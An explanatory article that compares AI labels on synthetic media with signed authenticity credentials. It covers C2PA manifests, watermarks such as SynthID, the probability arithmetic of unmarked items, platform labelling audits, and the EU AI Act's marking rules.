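# Labelling AI-generated content or certifying authentic content

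## The two designs and the signed record they share

Provenance systems for digital media record where an image, video, sound recording or text came from, and pass that information on to the audience. Photographers and publishers have long kept notes such as the camera settings, the date and the owner's name inside their files. These notes matter more now that anyone can use generative AI to make a convincing imitation of a press photograph.

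Two designs are in use. The first puts an AI label on synthetic content, meaning images, audio, video or text that AI generated or materially altered. The label is a notice to readers that AI made or altered the item. The second attaches an authenticity credential to authentic content, meaning content that comes from the camera, person or publisher it appears to come from. The credential is a signed record of the device or publisher the item came from.

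Suppose a newspaper publishes its photographer's picture of a flooded high street, with water up to the doorsteps. The same afternoon, somebody uses an image generator to show the same street with water up to the first-floor windows, and posts the result as a photograph. Both pictures appear in one social media feed. A platform that uses AI labels labels only the generated picture, while a platform that uses authenticity credentials shows a credential only on the newspaper's photograph.

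The two designs leave different items unmarked, with neither an AI label nor a credential. With AI labels, the unmarked items are real photographs and any AI images that escaped labelling. With credentials, they are AI images and any real photographs that no camera or publisher signed. An AI label depends on the company that runs the image generator, or on the platform, and anyone passing off an AI image as real has a reason to remove it. A credential depends on a publisher such as a newspaper, which wants readers to believe its pictures.

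A platform or a government can use both designs. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft technical report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes a California law that uses both. The law requires AI companies to put a hidden disclosure in the media their systems generate. From January 2028, it also requires manufacturers of cameras and recorders to offer users the option of attaching provenance data to what they capture.

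### Telling the pictures apart by eye

The evidence suggests that readers mostly cannot tell the two flood pictures apart by looking. If they could, they would need neither mark. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults correctly identify images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, compared with about 71% for early versions of the image generator Midjourney. Guessing would give 50%. If a reader started with even odds that a picture was real or AI-made, and was right 54% of the time about both kinds, a close look would move the odds to 54:46.

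People also scored slightly above chance in other tests. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people sort pictures into real and AI-generated, 20 at a time. They averaged 54% correct and improved little with repeated attempts, though Pavão had deliberately chosen difficult cases. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* describes a larger Microsoft quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and got 62% right. They did best on portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes.

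Accuracy also depends on the conditions. Hullman and Groh (2025) collected almost 750,000 judgements from about 50,000 participants and found that accuracy varied with the complexity of the scene, the kind of visual flaw, the time on display and whether a person had hand-picked the AI images. The last two probably make detection harder in a feed, because people scroll quickly and a deceiver may have chosen the best of many attempts.

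However, Macdonald (2026), in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*, reports that training people to look for the right visual cues nearly doubled their accuracy at spotting AI-generated faces. In some cases accuracy in the Australian National University study was close to perfect, according to Yildirim (2026) in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*. But the study tested faces rather than news scenes, and few people scrolling through a feed will have had the training. Visual cues also go out of date. An expert interviewed for CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) said that distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and other familiar giveaways have largely disappeared.

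### Authenticity and veracity

A reader who learns that a picture came from a camera still does not know whether the post is true. Veracity, meaning whether the claim an item makes or supports is true, is separate from how the item was made.

Suppose that a year later somebody reposts the newspaper's photograph with a caption placing it in a different town during that week's storm. The photograph is still authentic and its credential still valid, but the caption is false. A reader who opened the credential might notice the old date, but the credential would not flag the caption as wrong. Now suppose the newspaper prints an AI-generated illustration of the water coming over the embankment beside an accurate story, and describes the picture as AI-generated. The picture is synthetic, but what it conveys is true. It is also authentic in the sense used here, because it comes from the newspaper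 it appears to come from, and the newspaper could sign it.

If both designs worked perfectly, the marks would fall like this:

| Item | AI label | Authenticity credential | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with a correct caption | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same photograph, captioned as another town | No | Yes | No |
| AI imitation posted as a photograph | Yes | No | No |
| AI illustration of an accurate story | Yes | Only if the newspaper signs it | Yes |

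Neither column of marks matches the last column. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US government's standards institute, warns that provenance information can create a false sense of trust when content looks legitimate on every technical measure but has been taken out of context. Young and colleagues similarly argue that valid provenance data in a signed record does not prove that the content is true, and that how far to trust the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer.

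### What a C2PA manifest contains

Both kinds of mark can use the same signed record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard, also called C2PA, for such records. Readers see these records under the name Content Credentials. The record attached to a file is called its manifest. C2PA's developer guide, *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), divides the manifest into assertions, a claim and a claim signature.

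Assertions are statements about the file. For the flood photograph, they might give the time of capture, the camera model and any edits the picture desk made.

One assertion ties the manifest to this specific picture. It contains a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's data. Changing a single pixel changes the string. The computation skips the part of the file that holds the manifest, because adding the manifest would otherwise change the hash. C2PA requires exactly one such binding in every standard manifest. Without it, anyone could copy the manifest from the newspaper's photograph to the imitation.

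The claim lists references to the assertions, with a hash for each one. Changing any assertion, such as by entering a new date, therefore produces a mismatch with the claim.

Hashes alone would not stop a forger because, as NIST points out, someone who alters a file can recompute the hash and overwrite the old one. So the signer, here the newspaper or the maker of its camera, signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature but not to produce one. Because the claim contains the hashes of the assertions, and one assertion contains the hash of the picture, a single signature covers the claim, the assertions and the picture.

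Readers also need to know whose key it is. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities, issues a certificate stating who owns the public key. Websites prove their identity to browsers in much the same way.

The manifest is usually stored inside the file, and the standard supports JPEG images, PDF documents and common video and audio formats. The manifest can also be stored in a separate file, either next to the picture or online. Attaching a manifest to text is harder, because a paragraph generally loses its metadata when someone copies it from one program into another.

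### How a reader's software checks the manifest

When someone opens the flood photograph in software that supports C2PA, the software makes several checks:

1. It computes the hash of the picture and compares it with the hash in the assertion.
2. It computes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim.
3. It uses the public key to test the signature on the claim.
4. It reads the certificate and looks up whether the issuing authority is on a list of authorities that the software trusts.

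Each check blocks a different attempt at forgery. If the forger pastes the newspaper's manifest onto the imitation, the first check fails. If the forger also writes the imitation's hash into the assertion, the second check fails. If the forger then rewrites the claim to match, the third check fails, because the forger does not have the newspaper's private key. The forger can sign the new claim with a different key, and detection then depends on the certificate. Either it comes from an authority that the software does not trust, or it bears a name that is not the newspaper's, which helps only if the reader looks at the name.

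A forger can also delete the manifest. The picture then becomes an unmarked item, and no check can detect the deletion because nothing is left to check. Many online platforms also delete manifests, without any bad intent, when they remove metadata from uploaded files to protect privacy.

According to NIST, a manifest that passes every check establishes at most that the signer claims the information is accurate. The signer may be wrong, and the record may be incomplete. NIST gives the example of a camera that signs an image after AI software inside the camera has modified it. Attackers also occasionally break into certificate authorities and could then issue valid certificates under false names.

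### One field for both designs

None of these mechanisms is specific to AI or to cameras. Inside a manifest, the two designs differ mainly in a field called digitalSourceType, which is part of the entry describing how the file was created. The field's values come from a vocabulary maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry.

C2PA gives a sample record for an AI-generated image. It lists the action as "created", a time on 15 March 2026, and the software as version 3.5 of an invented product, Fabrikam Text2Image. The digitalSourceType is trainedAlgorithmicMedia, the value for an image that comes entirely from a model, with no existing picture as its main input. The camera that took the flood photograph could write the same kind of entry with its own details and the value digitalCapture, meaning a digital recording of a real scene.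 A platform could show an AI label for the first value and a credential for the second.

The vocabulary has values for the many files that fall between the two. The value compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia covers a photograph that someone has enhanced or combined with AI-generated imagery, compositeSynthetic covers a mixture with at least one AI-generated element, and humanEdits covers work by a person.

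These values can mislead software that reads only the latest one. When a person retouches an AI-generated image, the editing program writes a new manifest that refers back to the earlier version and describes the new change as humanEdits. The AI origin stays in the older manifest, so a viewer has to follow the chain back to find it. The field is also an assertion like any other, so if a dishonest program wrote digitalCapture into the manifest of a generated picture and signed it, the hashes and the signature would all match. The reader's only protection would be the software's list of trusted authorities and the care those authorities take in issuing certificates.

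### Watermarks, fingerprints and the origin of C2PA

Two other techniques can help when a manifest has been lost. One is a watermark, a signal hidden in the pixels or sound that a detector can read. It may carry an identifier that links to a stored copy of the manifest. A detector reads only the watermarks it was built for. Novak (2026) reports in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that Google's public checker recognises only media made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.

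A fingerprint is an identifier that a program computes from the content and compares with a database of known items. Unlike the hash in a manifest, which changes with the slightest alteration, the fingerprints used for this purpose stay the same through small edits, so a cropped or compressed copy can still match.

C2PA grew out of work on certifying authentic content. A Microsoft Research team under Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, built a prototype for certifying news reports, videos and transcripts, so that people could confirm that material from a trusted source had reached them unaltered. Microsoft later co-founded C2PA, and the work developed into Content Credentials. Disclosure of AI-generated content was added later. Young and colleagues, including Horvitz, now expect attention to shift back from AI-generated content to validating what is real, as more manufacturers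 build signing into their cameras. They work for Microsoft, so they have a stake in that outcome.

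## What a missing mark should tell a careful reader

A reader can learn something from the absence of both an AI label and a credential on a picture. How much depends on how common synthetic pictures are and on each scheme's coverage, which is the share of the items it is supposed to mark that carry the mark when people see them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two.

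Suppose a feed contains 1,000 pictures, 200 synthetic and 800 authentic, and nobody ever marks the wrong kind of picture. The input numbers in these examples are illustrative, not measurements.

### Labels, credentials and both together

If the platform labels 30% of the synthetic pictures, 60 of them get a label and 140 do not. Those 140 sit among 940 unlabelled pictures, so the chance that an unlabelled picture is synthetic falls from 20% to 14.9%. If the platform labels 90%, only 20 of the 820 unlabelled pictures are synthetic, or 2.4%. Writing s for the synthetic share and r for the share of synthetic items that carry a label, the chance that an item is synthetic, given that it has no label, is:

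P(synthetic | no label) = s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)]

Credentials push the probability the other way. If cameras and publishers certify 5% of the authentic pictures, 40 leave the uncertified group. Of the 960 that remain, 200 are synthetic, or 20.8%. If they certify 90%, 200 of the remaining 280 are synthetic, or 71.4%. With c for the share of authentic items that carry a credential:

P(synthetic | no credential) = s / [s + (1 − s)(1 − c)]

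A missing credential is therefore almost no evidence that a picture is synthetic while few cameras sign their pictures. In this feed, an uncertified picture is more likely to be synthetic than authentic only when more than 75% of authentic pictures carry a credential.

When a platform uses both designs, the formula for an item with neither mark is:

P(synthetic | unmarked) = s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)(1 − c)]

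The table gives the result for several levels of coverage, starting from a synthetic share of 20%.

| | No AI labels | 30% of synthetic items labelled | 90% of synthetic items labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credentials | 20.0% | 14.9% | 2.4% |
| 5% of authentic items certified | 20.8% | 15.6% | 2.6% |
| 90% of authentic items certified | 71.4% | 63.6% | 20.0% |

The probability in the bottom right corner equals its starting value. When r equals c, the two schemes remove the same proportion of synthetic and authentic items, so the mix among the unmarked items doesn't change. A missing mark is evidence only if synthetic and authentic items lack marks at different rates. Readers of that feed are still better off than readers of a feed without marks, because 900 of the 1,000 pictures now carry a mark and readers are left unsure about only 100.

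Fact-checkers' warnings work like AI labels in this respect. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied warnings attached to only some false headlines. The implied truth effect is a rise in belief in items without a warning, caused by the warnings on other items. Their formal model shows that Bayesian updating can produce this effect, so readers need not be confused or careless to show it. The counterpart for AI labels is the implied authenticity effect, a rise in the belief that unlabelled items are real. With 30% of synthetic items labelled, a careful reader should show an implied authenticity effect of about five percentage points. Experiments can test whether real readers show a larger effect.

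Google cites the implied truth effect as a reason not to sort pictures into "AI" and "not AI" on its Pixel 10 phone. If only synthetic content is labelled, the company argues, users falsely believe that everything else is not AI. It prefers to separate media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without it. The arithmetic only partly supports this argument. If the labels are accurate, a missing label is a reason to trust a picture somewhat more, though not to assume it is real. And while few cameras sign their pictures, nearly everything in a feed lacks proof, so readers learn very little from Google's division about most of what they see.

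### Forged credentials and mistaken labels

Real schemes make errors. Suppose forgers manage to attach a valid-looking credential to 1% of synthetic pictures, for instance by getting a dishonest program to sign them as camera recordings. That is 2 pictures out of the 200. How much harm they do depends on how many genuine credentials surround them. With f for the share of synthetic items that carry a forged credential:

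P(synthetic | credential) = sf / [sf + (1 − s)c]

If 90% of authentic pictures carry credentials, there are 720 genuine credentials alongside the 2 forged ones, and a certified picture has a 0.3% chance of being synthetic. If 5% do, there are 40 genuine credentials, and the chance is 4.8%. If only 1% do, there are 8, and the chance is 20%. That is the same as for a picture picked at random, so the credential is useless. The same forgery rate therefore does the most damage in the early years of a scheme, when few cameras and publishers sign their pictures.

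The share of authentic pictures also affects how often an AI label is wrong. Suppose the platform has 200 synthetic pictures and 800 authentic ones, and it labels 30% of the synthetic pictures and wrongly labels 5% of the authentic ones. It then labels 60 synthetic pictures and 40 authentic ones, so 40% of the labels are wrong. The 5% error rate has this large an effect because there are four times as many authentic pictures as synthetic ones.

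Mistaken labels and forged credentials barely change what a reader should infer from a missing mark. Mistaken labels raise the chance that an unlabelled picture is synthetic from 14.9% to 15.6%. At 5% credential coverage, forgeries lower the chance that an uncertified picture is synthetic from 20.8% to 20.7%. These errors mislead readers far more when they rely on a visible mark than when they draw conclusions from a missing one.

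### Origin and deception

Synthetic pictures include both the newspaper's AI illustration and the fake flood photograph, and most readers worry about the fake. The share of pictures that are synthetic can fall even if the share of fakes like the flood photograph does not.

Suppose that of every 100 items, 80 are authentic, 15 are harmlessly synthetic and 5 are deceptive, meaning that somebody made them with AI and passed them off as real. The platform labels 60% of the harmless items, many of whose makers are happy to disclose, but only 5% of the deceptive ones. For 2,000 items the result is:

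| | All items | Labelled | Unlabelled | Share of unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 | 88.2% |
| Harmlessly synthetic | 300 | 180 | 120 | 6.6% |
| Deceptive | 100 | 5 | 95 | 5.2% |

The synthetic share of unlabelled items has fallen from 20% to 11.8%, so readers are right to trust the origin of an unlabelled item more than before. But the deceptive share has risen from 5% to 5.2%, as happens whenever deceptive items are labelled less often than items in general. The platform labels 9.25% of all items, and it would have to label the same percentage of deceptive ones to keep their share at 5%.

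The rise is small. Even if the platform labelled every harmless item and no deceptive ones, the deceptive share would reach only 5.9%. Readers are more likely to go wrong by assuming that deception falls in proportion to synthetic content. They would then estimate the deceptive share at about 3%, when it is 5.2%.

Credentials avoid this problem because a deceiver cannot leave the uncertified group without forging one. If 90% of authentic items carried a credential, 17.9% of the uncertified group would be deceptive, up from 5%. A missing credential would then be a real warning sign, though more than four in five uncertified items would still not be deceptive, and most of those would be harmless AI images. At 5% coverage, the deceptive share would be 5.2%, the same as under the labelling scheme.

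The low labelling rate for deceptive items is an assumption, but the incentives make it plausible. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) mathematically models a platform that requires creators to disclose their use of AI. Each creator can work without AI, use it and disclose it, or use it and hide it. Creators who disclose lose some of the audience's regard, and audiences differ in how much they mind AI. Creators who hide their use avoid that loss unless the platform's detector catches them, in which case they are penalised and lose further trust.

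In Wu and colleagues' model, when AI content is of moderate quality, creators whose audiences mind AI least disclose it, a middle group hides it, and those whose audiences mind most work without AI. Their example assumes a detector that is right 60% of the time and a further 20% loss of value for work caught undisclosed. With those values and no other penalty, their equations imply that disclosing is better for a creator than hiding only if the audience is tolerant enough that labelled work keeps at least 77% of its value.

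The model covers creators who want an audience, not people trying to deceive, but the same reasoning applies to the person who posted the imitation flood picture. A fake photograph loses nearly all its value to its maker if it is labelled as fake, so the deceiver is in the same position as creators with the least tolerant audiences. In the model, those creators go back to working without AI. The deceiver cannot, because there was no water at the first-floor windows to photograph. The deceiver will therefore hide the use of AI, or give up if the likely penalty is high enough.

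The model gives little reason to expect platforms to impose such penalties on their own. A profit-maximising platform sets a high penalty while AI content is poor, lowers it as the content improves, and eventually drops it. A legal penalty could change that if the authorities could find the person responsible.

### The argument that silence reveals the worst

A missing credential is informative only when coverage is high, and economists have an argument for why coverage might rise to 100% without any law. They developed it for sellers who know more than their customers about product quality.

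Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box that holds up to 100. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or write a statement on it such as "at least six", but may not lie. A rational customer assumes that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples inside would have gained by writing "at least three". For the same reason, a customer who reads "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and states the true number.

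Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The salesman can always get the buyer to value the product at what the facts justify by disclosing everything, so he never accepts less. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy values products correctly on average, so if no product is undervalued, none can be overvalued. Withholding facts therefore gains the salesman nothing, and the buyer treats any missing information with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

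Economists call this process unravelling, and it could in principle work for credentials. At 5% coverage, an honest photographer who does not sign faces only slight suspicion, but if signing is free, even that is reason enough to sign. Each photographer who signs raises the synthetic share of unsigned pictures, which gives the remaining honest photographers a stronger reason to sign. The process stops only when every authentic picture has a credential, so that any picture without one is synthetic.

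There is no such pressure to label AI-generated content. As labelling spreads, readers trust unlabelled content more, and people who hide their use of AI benefit from that trust.

### The conditions that fail for pictures

Unravelling depends on strong assumptions, and in many markets sellers do not disclose everything. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews these assumptions. Several of them plainly do not hold for pictures in a feed.

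A reader can safely infer that an unmarked picture isn't genuine only if disclosure is no burden. When it is a burden, only sellers above some level of quality find it worthwhile. Photographers need a camera or program that can sign their pictures, and a photographer at a protest may not want to attach a time and place to a picture. People with genuine photographs may therefore decide to go without a credential.

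The audience also has to know that the evidence exists. Milgrom assumes that a buyer can detect when a salesman is holding something back. A reader of an uncertified picture cannot tell whether the photographer declined to sign it, had a phone too old to sign it, or signed it before a platform removed the manifest. A fake can therefore pass as one of these innocent cases. Milgrom suggested studying sellers who have different amounts of evidence when buyers cannot verify how much each one has, but did not pursue the idea. Photographers are in nearly the same position as those sellers.

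Quality also has to be measurable on a single scale, but a picture can score well on origin and badly on truthfulness, as the miscaptioned flood photograph does.

Finally, readers have to notice credentials, understand them and know roughly how common they are. A reader who does not know s or c cannot work out what a missing credential means. Dranove and Jin point out that sellers can keep quiet when customers are inattentive or draw naive conclusions from silence. They note that restaurants did not usually disclose their hygiene reports until regulation required it.

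A single publisher known for signing its photographs comes closest to meeting the conditions. Suppose a newspaper signs 99% of its photographs, and 20% of the pictures circulating under its name are synthetic. A picture under its name with no credential is then 96% likely to be synthetic. If a platform strips the credentials from half of the signed photographs, the figure drops to 33%. A careful reader should therefore ask how often pictures from this source carry a credential on this platform.

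### A laboratory test of the inference

Even where the conditions hold, people may not reason as the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act with or without it. If unravelling worked, senders would have disclosed nearly everything.

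Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggested that, without repeated feedback, many were "insufficiently skeptical" about what senders had withheld. Senders could benefit from withholding information because receivers did not assume the worst about it.

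Jin and colleagues did not study photographs, but people scrolling through a feed probably resemble the receivers who got no feedback, because they seldom learn whether an unmarked picture was real. While only 5% of authentic pictures carry credentials, trusting unmarked pictures too much would do these people hardly any harm, because a missing credential is almost no reason for suspicion. At 90% coverage, the same people would be trusting unmarked pictures even though 71% of them were synthetic.

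## How AI-generated content is marked, and how much goes unlabelled

Whether readers see an AI label depends on what several companies do in turn. Suppose the person who faked the flood picture made it with ChatGPT. OpenAI attaches a signed C2PA manifest to the file and hides a watermark in the pixels. The person uploads the picture to a social media platform, which shrinks it, compresses it and saves it as a new file. The platform may then look for a manifest or a watermark. Even if it finds one, it may not show a label.

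OpenAI has put both a manifest and a watermark on its images since May 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that neither is enough alone, because uploads, resizing, changes of file format and screenshots can all destroy a manifest, while a watermark survives more of these changes but holds less information.

### How SynthID hides a watermark

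The watermark in the ChatGPT picture is SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for images, which Google had by then applied to more than ten billion images and video frames.

SynthID consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished image and returns a copy with pixel changes too small to notice. The decoder takes any image and outputs a score, which should be high if the encoder has marked the image and low if it has not.

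Google trains the two networks together. The encoder marks an image, a program alters the result at random, for instance by cropping or compressing it, and the decoder scores what is left. The decoder also scores altered images that have no watermark. Training then adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes. With x for the original image, f for the encoder, g for the decoder, τ for the random alteration and ℓ for the penalty for a wrong answer, the goal is to:

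minimise E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The first term penalises missed watermarks and the second penalises false alarms. The function d measures how different two images look, and ε is the largest difference the designers allow. A larger ε helps the watermark survive heavier editing but makes it easier to see. The watermark can also carry a message, such as which model or customer produced the image, but a longer message is harder to recover after editing.

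Gowal and colleagues found that no automatic measure of visual difference could replace human judgement, so they showed people either the original or the watermarked version of an image and asked them to point out flaws. They counted a watermark as invisible if people reported flaws about equally often in both versions.

### Detection as a statistical test

Someone has to choose the decoder score above which an image counts as watermarked, because editing lowers the scores of watermarked images and a few ordinary photographs score high by chance.

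Gowal and colleagues set the threshold with a hypothesis test. The starting assumption is that the image has no watermark. They collect n images that they know to be unwatermarked, score them all, and count how many score at least as high as the image they are checking:

p = (1 + number of unwatermarked images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose the collection holds 9,999 images and 4 of them score at least as high as the flood picture. Then p is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. A checker that reports a watermark whenever p is 0.1% or less will wrongly flag at most 0.1% of unwatermarked images, provided those images resemble the ones in the collection. The collection has to be large because, with only 99 images, p could not fall below 1%.

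With a stricter threshold, the checker flags fewer unwatermarked images (false positives) but misses more watermarked ones (false negatives). The checker can run a second test against a collection of watermarked images, and give no answer when the score is inconclusive.

In the earlier feed, where the platform labelled 30% of the synthetic pictures, a false-positive rate of 5% made 40% of the labels wrong. A rate of 1% would make nearly 12% of them wrong, and a rate of 0.1% only 1.3%. But if a platform checked 100 million pictures with the same mix of synthetic and authentic ones, a rate of 0.1% would still label 80,000 authentic pictures as AI-generated.

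SynthID did well in Google's own benchmark. Gowal and colleagues used 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of alteration to test the version that Google offers to partners, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The decoder detected 99.98% of the watermarks after alterations of random strength, and 99.72% after alterations at their harshest settings. The best competing system, from Meta, detected 90.6% and 83.4%. But Google chose the alterations and trains SynthID to withstand common edits, so the results show how well it survives ordinary editing of a kind Google expected, and are weak evidence of how well it would survive deliberate attacks.

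### Why text is harder

An encoder can watermark an image by slightly changing hundreds of thousands of pixels without anyone noticing. A paragraph has perhaps a hundred words, all visible to readers, so text watermarks work by influencing which words the model chooses.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known method for watermarking text in 2023. Before the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), the software divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. The division looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. The model favours green tokens, and the detector counts them. If half the vocabulary is green each time, about half the tokens in ordinary text will be green, so a large surplus of green tokens is evidence of a watermark.

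The evidence builds up slowly. Suppose 65% of the tokens in watermarked text are green, and the detector may wrongly flag at most 0.1% of ordinary passages. Treating each token as an independent draw gives these results:

| Length of passage | Green tokens needed | Watermarked passages detected |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 21 | 3% |
| 200 tokens | 123 | 87% |
| 400 tokens | 232 | 99.9% |

Some passages also have only one correct next word at each point, such as when a user asks for the text of a famous speech, and favouring green tokens there would introduce errors. Gowal and colleagues mention that text watermarking leaves such fully predictable passages unmarked. Paraphrasing watermarked text also replaces the tokens used to detect the watermark.

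### Where the marks get lost

Some generators never add a mark. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that the version of OpenAI's video generator Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor a manifest. Images generated before a company adopted watermarking have no watermark either. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where they can stop it from adding a mark.

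A screenshot looks the same as the original, but it is a new file and has no manifest. The watermark often survives a screenshot, but not every kind of copying. The EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, found that Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. It also describes a Reuters test from July 2026 in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's images after cropping. Meta replied that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

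People can also remove marks on purpose. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. The designer has to keep the watermark invisible, but an attacker may not mind some visible damage to the picture. In May 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, noted that several websites already claimed to remove SynthID watermarks.

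Even when an AI-generated picture keeps its mark, it may be labelled on one platform and not on another, because platforms can check for different marks. In March 2026, according to the press standards body IPTC (2026), Meta's generator recorded the AI origin in the ordinary metadata field for photographs, while OpenAI and Google recorded it in C2PA manifests, using different versions of the standard. LinkedIn read manifests but not the ordinary field, and Instagram apparently did the reverse. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's more complex manifests.

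Finally, a platform may read the mark but show users nothing. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

### How often platforms show a label

In October 2025, The Washington Post tested whether the marking on an AI-generated video reaches viewers. Its reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. The test used a single Sora clip in a single month, so it does not show how much AI content the platforms label overall.

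Indicator ran a larger audit in the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table shows the results, and what they would mean in a feed where 20% of pictures are synthetic and the platform never labels an authentic one:

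| Platform | Synthetic items labelled, March 2026 | Chance that an unlabelled picture is synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | 7.6% |
| Pinterest | 67% | 7.6% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 11% |
| TikTok | About 33% | 14% |
| Instagram | 14% | 18% |

A missing label is therefore fairly good evidence of authenticity for a picture on LinkedIn, but hardly any evidence for one on Instagram. The results for LinkedIn and Pinterest probably overstate how well the two platforms label AI pictures in general, because Indicator posted material from three large companies that mostly mark their output. Real users also post screenshots and pictures from generators that add no mark.

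AI Forensics, a research group that investigates online platforms, examined search results instead. About half of the posts with AI imagery in TikTok's results had a label. On Instagram 23% did, but the sample was only 13 posts. The researchers had to recognise the AI imagery themselves, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Accounts specialising in automated AI content produced over 80% of the AI posts found on TikTok. The people running these accounts may have less reason to hide their use of AI than someone faking a news photograph, which could explain why a larger share of TikTok posts had labels here than in Indicator's audit.

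### Which companies mark their output

More companies adopted both kinds of mark during 2026. EBU reviewed the largest after the summer, and together with OpenAI's and Indicator's reports its review gives this picture:

| Company | C2PA manifest | Watermark | Public detector covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | SynthID | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI | Yes | SynthID on images and audio | Images, audio |
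| Meta | Apparently not from meta.ai in March 2026 | Its own, Content Seal | Images, video, audio |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | Yes | Yes | Images, video |

In May, Indicator reported that the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice generator ElevenLabs were adopting SynthID too. OpenAI extended its marking to text in October, but only in the EU, where the law requires it.

A watermark is of little use to the public without a detector that can read it. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies with popular AI generators. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

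Fact-checkers also have to know which detector to use. Someone checking the flood picture might have to upload it to OpenAI's tool, then Google's, then Meta's. If none of them finds a mark, the picture could still have come from a generator that doesn't add one, so OpenAI's tool reports no conclusion when it finds neither a manifest nor a watermark.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer generative AI systems, to mark the systems' output so that software can detect it as AI-generated. Deployers, the organisations and people who use those systems, must tell the public when they publish a deepfake or certain AI-generated text. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page gives the starting date for both duties as 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until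 2 December to add marks. The platform audits all took place before these dates, so they do not measure the law's effect.

Providers' marks are meant for software to read, and the law requires a visible label on an AI image only if it is a deepfake. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) defines deepfakes as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) adds that, under the Commission's final guidelines of July 2026, the content need only resemble something that could plausibly exist to meet the resemblance test. The fake flood picture is plainly a deepfake, but an AI cartoon of the flood would not be, so its publisher would not have to label it, although the provider would still have to mark the file.

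Deployers must tell readers when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a less intrusive notice, for instance in the closing credits.

The law does not specify a marking technique, but a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, does. Companies that sign it gain a recognised way to show that they comply with the law, but signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Code is based on the view that no single technique is effective, robust, reliable and interoperable enough, so it calls for at least two layers of marking on most content: digitally signed metadata with a timestamp, and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026) points out that C2PA is the only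 existing technology that meets the Code's description of the signed metadata.

The Code accepts a single layer of marking for plain text, which cannot carry metadata, and for AI built into a closed physical product. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the Code requires a watermark only on text longer than 200 tokens. The detector in the example above would miss about 13% of watermarked passages at that length. The Commission's guidelines exempt translations, computer code, short outputs, and output that one machine sends to another. They also exempt some internal business uses, if the output stays inside the organisation and the company guards against misuse.

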